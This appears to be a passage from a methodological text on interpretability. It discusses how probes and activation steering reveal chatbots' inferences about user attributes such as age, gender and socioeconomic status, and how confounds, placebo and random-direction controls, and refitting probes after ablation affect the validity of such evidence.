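In their 2024 dashboard study, Chen, Wu and colleagues steered the chatbot with a separate set of probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's message. Garg found that these probes were less accurate than word counts on the same role-played conversations, so the evidence for the probes' directions has to come from how steering along them changes the chatbot's answers.

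In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several chatbots with a causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. They first used probes to measure how a user's attributes change the activations. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction and measured how the chatbots' answers to 120 requests changed.

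Steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. As the team raised the estimate of socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items. Probes trained on role-played users also identified the self-reported gender of Reddit users with 89.5% accuracy, so the directions are not limited to artificial text.

The comparison with stated attributes is the most informative of these results, because a stated age or gender doesn't come with the rest of a role-played conversation. It isn't decisive, because a stated attribute can also change what the network predicts about the user's interests. The price results are more ambiguous, because a direction that encoded talk of luxury would also raise prices, just as luxury topics raised salary recommendations in the study of real conversations. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because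 of confounding variables.

Their data originally included non-binary users, but the team removed the category because non-binary gender was confused with sexual orientation in both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers. Steering along the direction the classifiers learned for non-binary gender could have changed the chatbot's answers through either attribute.

### Why a confounded direction can still work

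In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users, topic matches age group for 80% of them. Suppose the network stores age as +1 or −1 along a direction u, and topic as +1 or −1 along another direction t, at right angles to u. Topic then averages 0.6 among older users and −0.6 among younger ones. The difference between the two groups' average activations is

p = 2u + 1.2t

Steering with a = 0.5 therefore changes age by 1 and topic by 0.6. The next table shows the resulting change in an output that depends on age, topic or an equal mixture of both. The last two columns use directions from balanced data, in which age and topic are independent.

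| What the output depends on | Age direction, original data | Age direction, balanced data | Topic direction, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only age | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only topic | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on each | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the original data, steering "for age" works in every row, including the one where the network ignores age, because the direction mixes age and topic. Comparing the balanced directions for age and topic distinguishes the rows. A probe's weights would also mix age and topic, though usually in different proportions.

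*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for image generation, computed from prompts that paired young women with old men. Steering along it changed the gender of the people in the images as well as their age. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that differences of averages can also reflect topic, writing style or length, and that hidden imbalances can remain even after a researcher balances the data.

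Balancing also can't separate an attribute from a confound if the network itself combines them. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), language models inferred users' gender from stereotyped topics, sometimes contradicting the users' stated gender. For example, when a man discussed designing clothes, Gemma 2 inferred that he was a woman. Steering with the probe's weights moved the models' internal estimate back towards the stated gender. Cases where the topic and the attribute conflict are also useful for testing which of the two a steering direction follows.

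A vector can also push the network towards particular answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built from the difference between a model's successes and failures. If the failures are mostly in one class, the vector captures a preference for one label over the other. Applying the vector to a task with a different rule can reveal the problem. Proposed remedies include balancing the classes before subtracting and removing the part of the vector that points towards the output labels.

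For user attributes, a researcher could ask a question for which the attribute should lower the number in the answer. Adding a "high socioeconomic status" vector might raise both salary recommendations and prices simply by making large numbers more likely. In that case, it should also raise the discount the network says the user needs, whereas that discount should fall if the vector makes the network treat the user as rich.

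### Random and placebo directions

The minimum control for steering is a random direction of the same length. Comparing steering only with no steering isn't enough, because even a random direction can change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength. Compared with this random direction, steering along the probe's direction still raised the outcome by 23.7 points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 17.8. The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between random directions.

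*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three stricter controls across 109 steering settings. The first matched the steering vector's length. The second used vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and the third matched how much the steering vector disrupted answers to unrelated prompts. Steering moved the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls had effects close to zero.

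These controls show that the direction matters, but not that it represents the intended attribute. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random vector typically has an overlap of only 1/√512, or about 4%, with any given direction, so it would barely affect either skill or disorder. Shuffling all the labels has a similar limitation. Shuffling them within each level of the confound would avoid it.

A placebo direction is a stricter comparison because it represents a related concept that should not have the effect. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* steered a 270-million-parameter chess network along a direction for pins. The placebo direction represented a broader pattern, in which a king and a piece such as a rook or bishop stand on the same line. The two directions were nearly at right angles, yet at the same strength the placebo changed the network's evaluations more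 than the pin direction. The pin direction's effect is therefore not good evidence that the network uses pins specifically.

Results can also differ between networks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for a target task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824, while the comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, but three comparison vectors with meaningful structure had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector had an effect of only 0.175, so a researcher who used it as the only control would have wrongly concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the target.

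*SteerCheck* (2026) tests whether researchers can attribute a steering effect to the direction's label. It found that a vector for reducing toxic language passed this test in one model but failed it in another. Suitable placebos for a user-age direction would include directions for topic, formality and message length.

### Refitting the probe after ablation

Ablation can also mislead, because the information may survive it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation stores the same attribute twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Ablation leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the attribute from the second number. The network's performance collapses if it uses only the first number and stays the same if it uses only the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the attribute, because the attribute is still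 there.

Jiang tested this in small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. In one network, accuracy rose from 0.987 to 0.988.

A more thorough method, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, is to remove one probe's direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. When Jiang applied it to the odd-or-even task, the conclusions changed. Removing a single direction had reduced the small networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, but removing many directions reduced it by over three quarters in most of them. In two larger pretrained networks, the reductions were 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

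The erasure was incomplete in most runs on the larger networks, so these losses may understate how much those networks depended on the information. In one run, removing 23 directions made the answer unreadable to a linear probe, but the network still solved the task. A nonlinear copy of the information could explain this, since the method removes only what a linear probe can find.

Removing many directions makes the opposite error more likely, because it can also remove a confound. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely partly on correlated features even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Many training methods search for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, and a correlated feature can widen that gap.

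They then trained classifiers on tweets by people of the same gender or race, so the classifiers could not have learned to use the attribute. Removing it should have made no difference. But when the attribute was correlated with the task in the data used for removal, the classifiers' accuracy eventually fell below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher would have been wrong to take this drop as evidence that the classifiers used the attribute.

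Elazar and colleagues had included a check for this kind of damage. After removing a property, they gave its true value back to BERT and retrained the final step. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%. For the grammatical relations between words, it recovered only to 73.8%, compared with 94.1% originally, which suggests that the removal had also deleted other information.

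After ablating an attribute such as age, a researcher can fit new probes for age and topic, using a group of people in which the two are independent. The age probe's accuracy should fall to 50%, while the topic probe should be as accurate as before. If the topic probe has also become less accurate, a change in the chatbot's answers could be due to the loss of either age or topic information.

### Checking what else changes

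Karvonen also removed pieces from the networks' representation of the board by subtracting the probe's direction for a piece on a particular square. After this edit, 92% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% before. But in one example, removing a pawn also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct. Probes for properties that should stay the same can reveal such side effects. Someone steering a chatbot's estimate of age should also check its estimates of gender and education, and its answers to questions where age is irrelevant.

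The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In the study of pins, steering often changed the network's evaluation of a position but rarely changed the move it recommended. Reporting only the evaluations would have exaggerated the effect on play. The probe also worked best at a different layer from the one where the intervention had the most effect. Jiang found the same in pretrained networks, so a test run only at the probe's best layer can miss the network's use of the attribute.

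### Readable, faithful and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested whether demographic groups with similar opinions also have similar activations in the language model Mistral-7B. It used American survey data on 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani calls this similarity fidelity and measures it as the correlation between the groups' distances in opinions and their distances in activations. For groups defined by age and party, the correlation reached 0.63 after correction for picking the best of 1,089 locations in the network.

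The model's answers hardly reflected this structure. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their average error. The prompts stated the identity, so the model didn't even have to infer it.

Robbani then used patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology (p = 0.002), where fidelity was only 0.30. For age and party, the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Robbani also patched a single component whose activations reflected real differences in opinion for all six types of group. For groups defined by race and religion, this moved the answers slightly in the wrong direction on average, and it did worse than patching random components in all 12 pairs tested.

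Fidelity therefore did not reliably predict which identities affected the answers. However, the patching experiments covered only one model, and they changed one layer at a time, so copies of the information in other layers could have hidden some of the effect.
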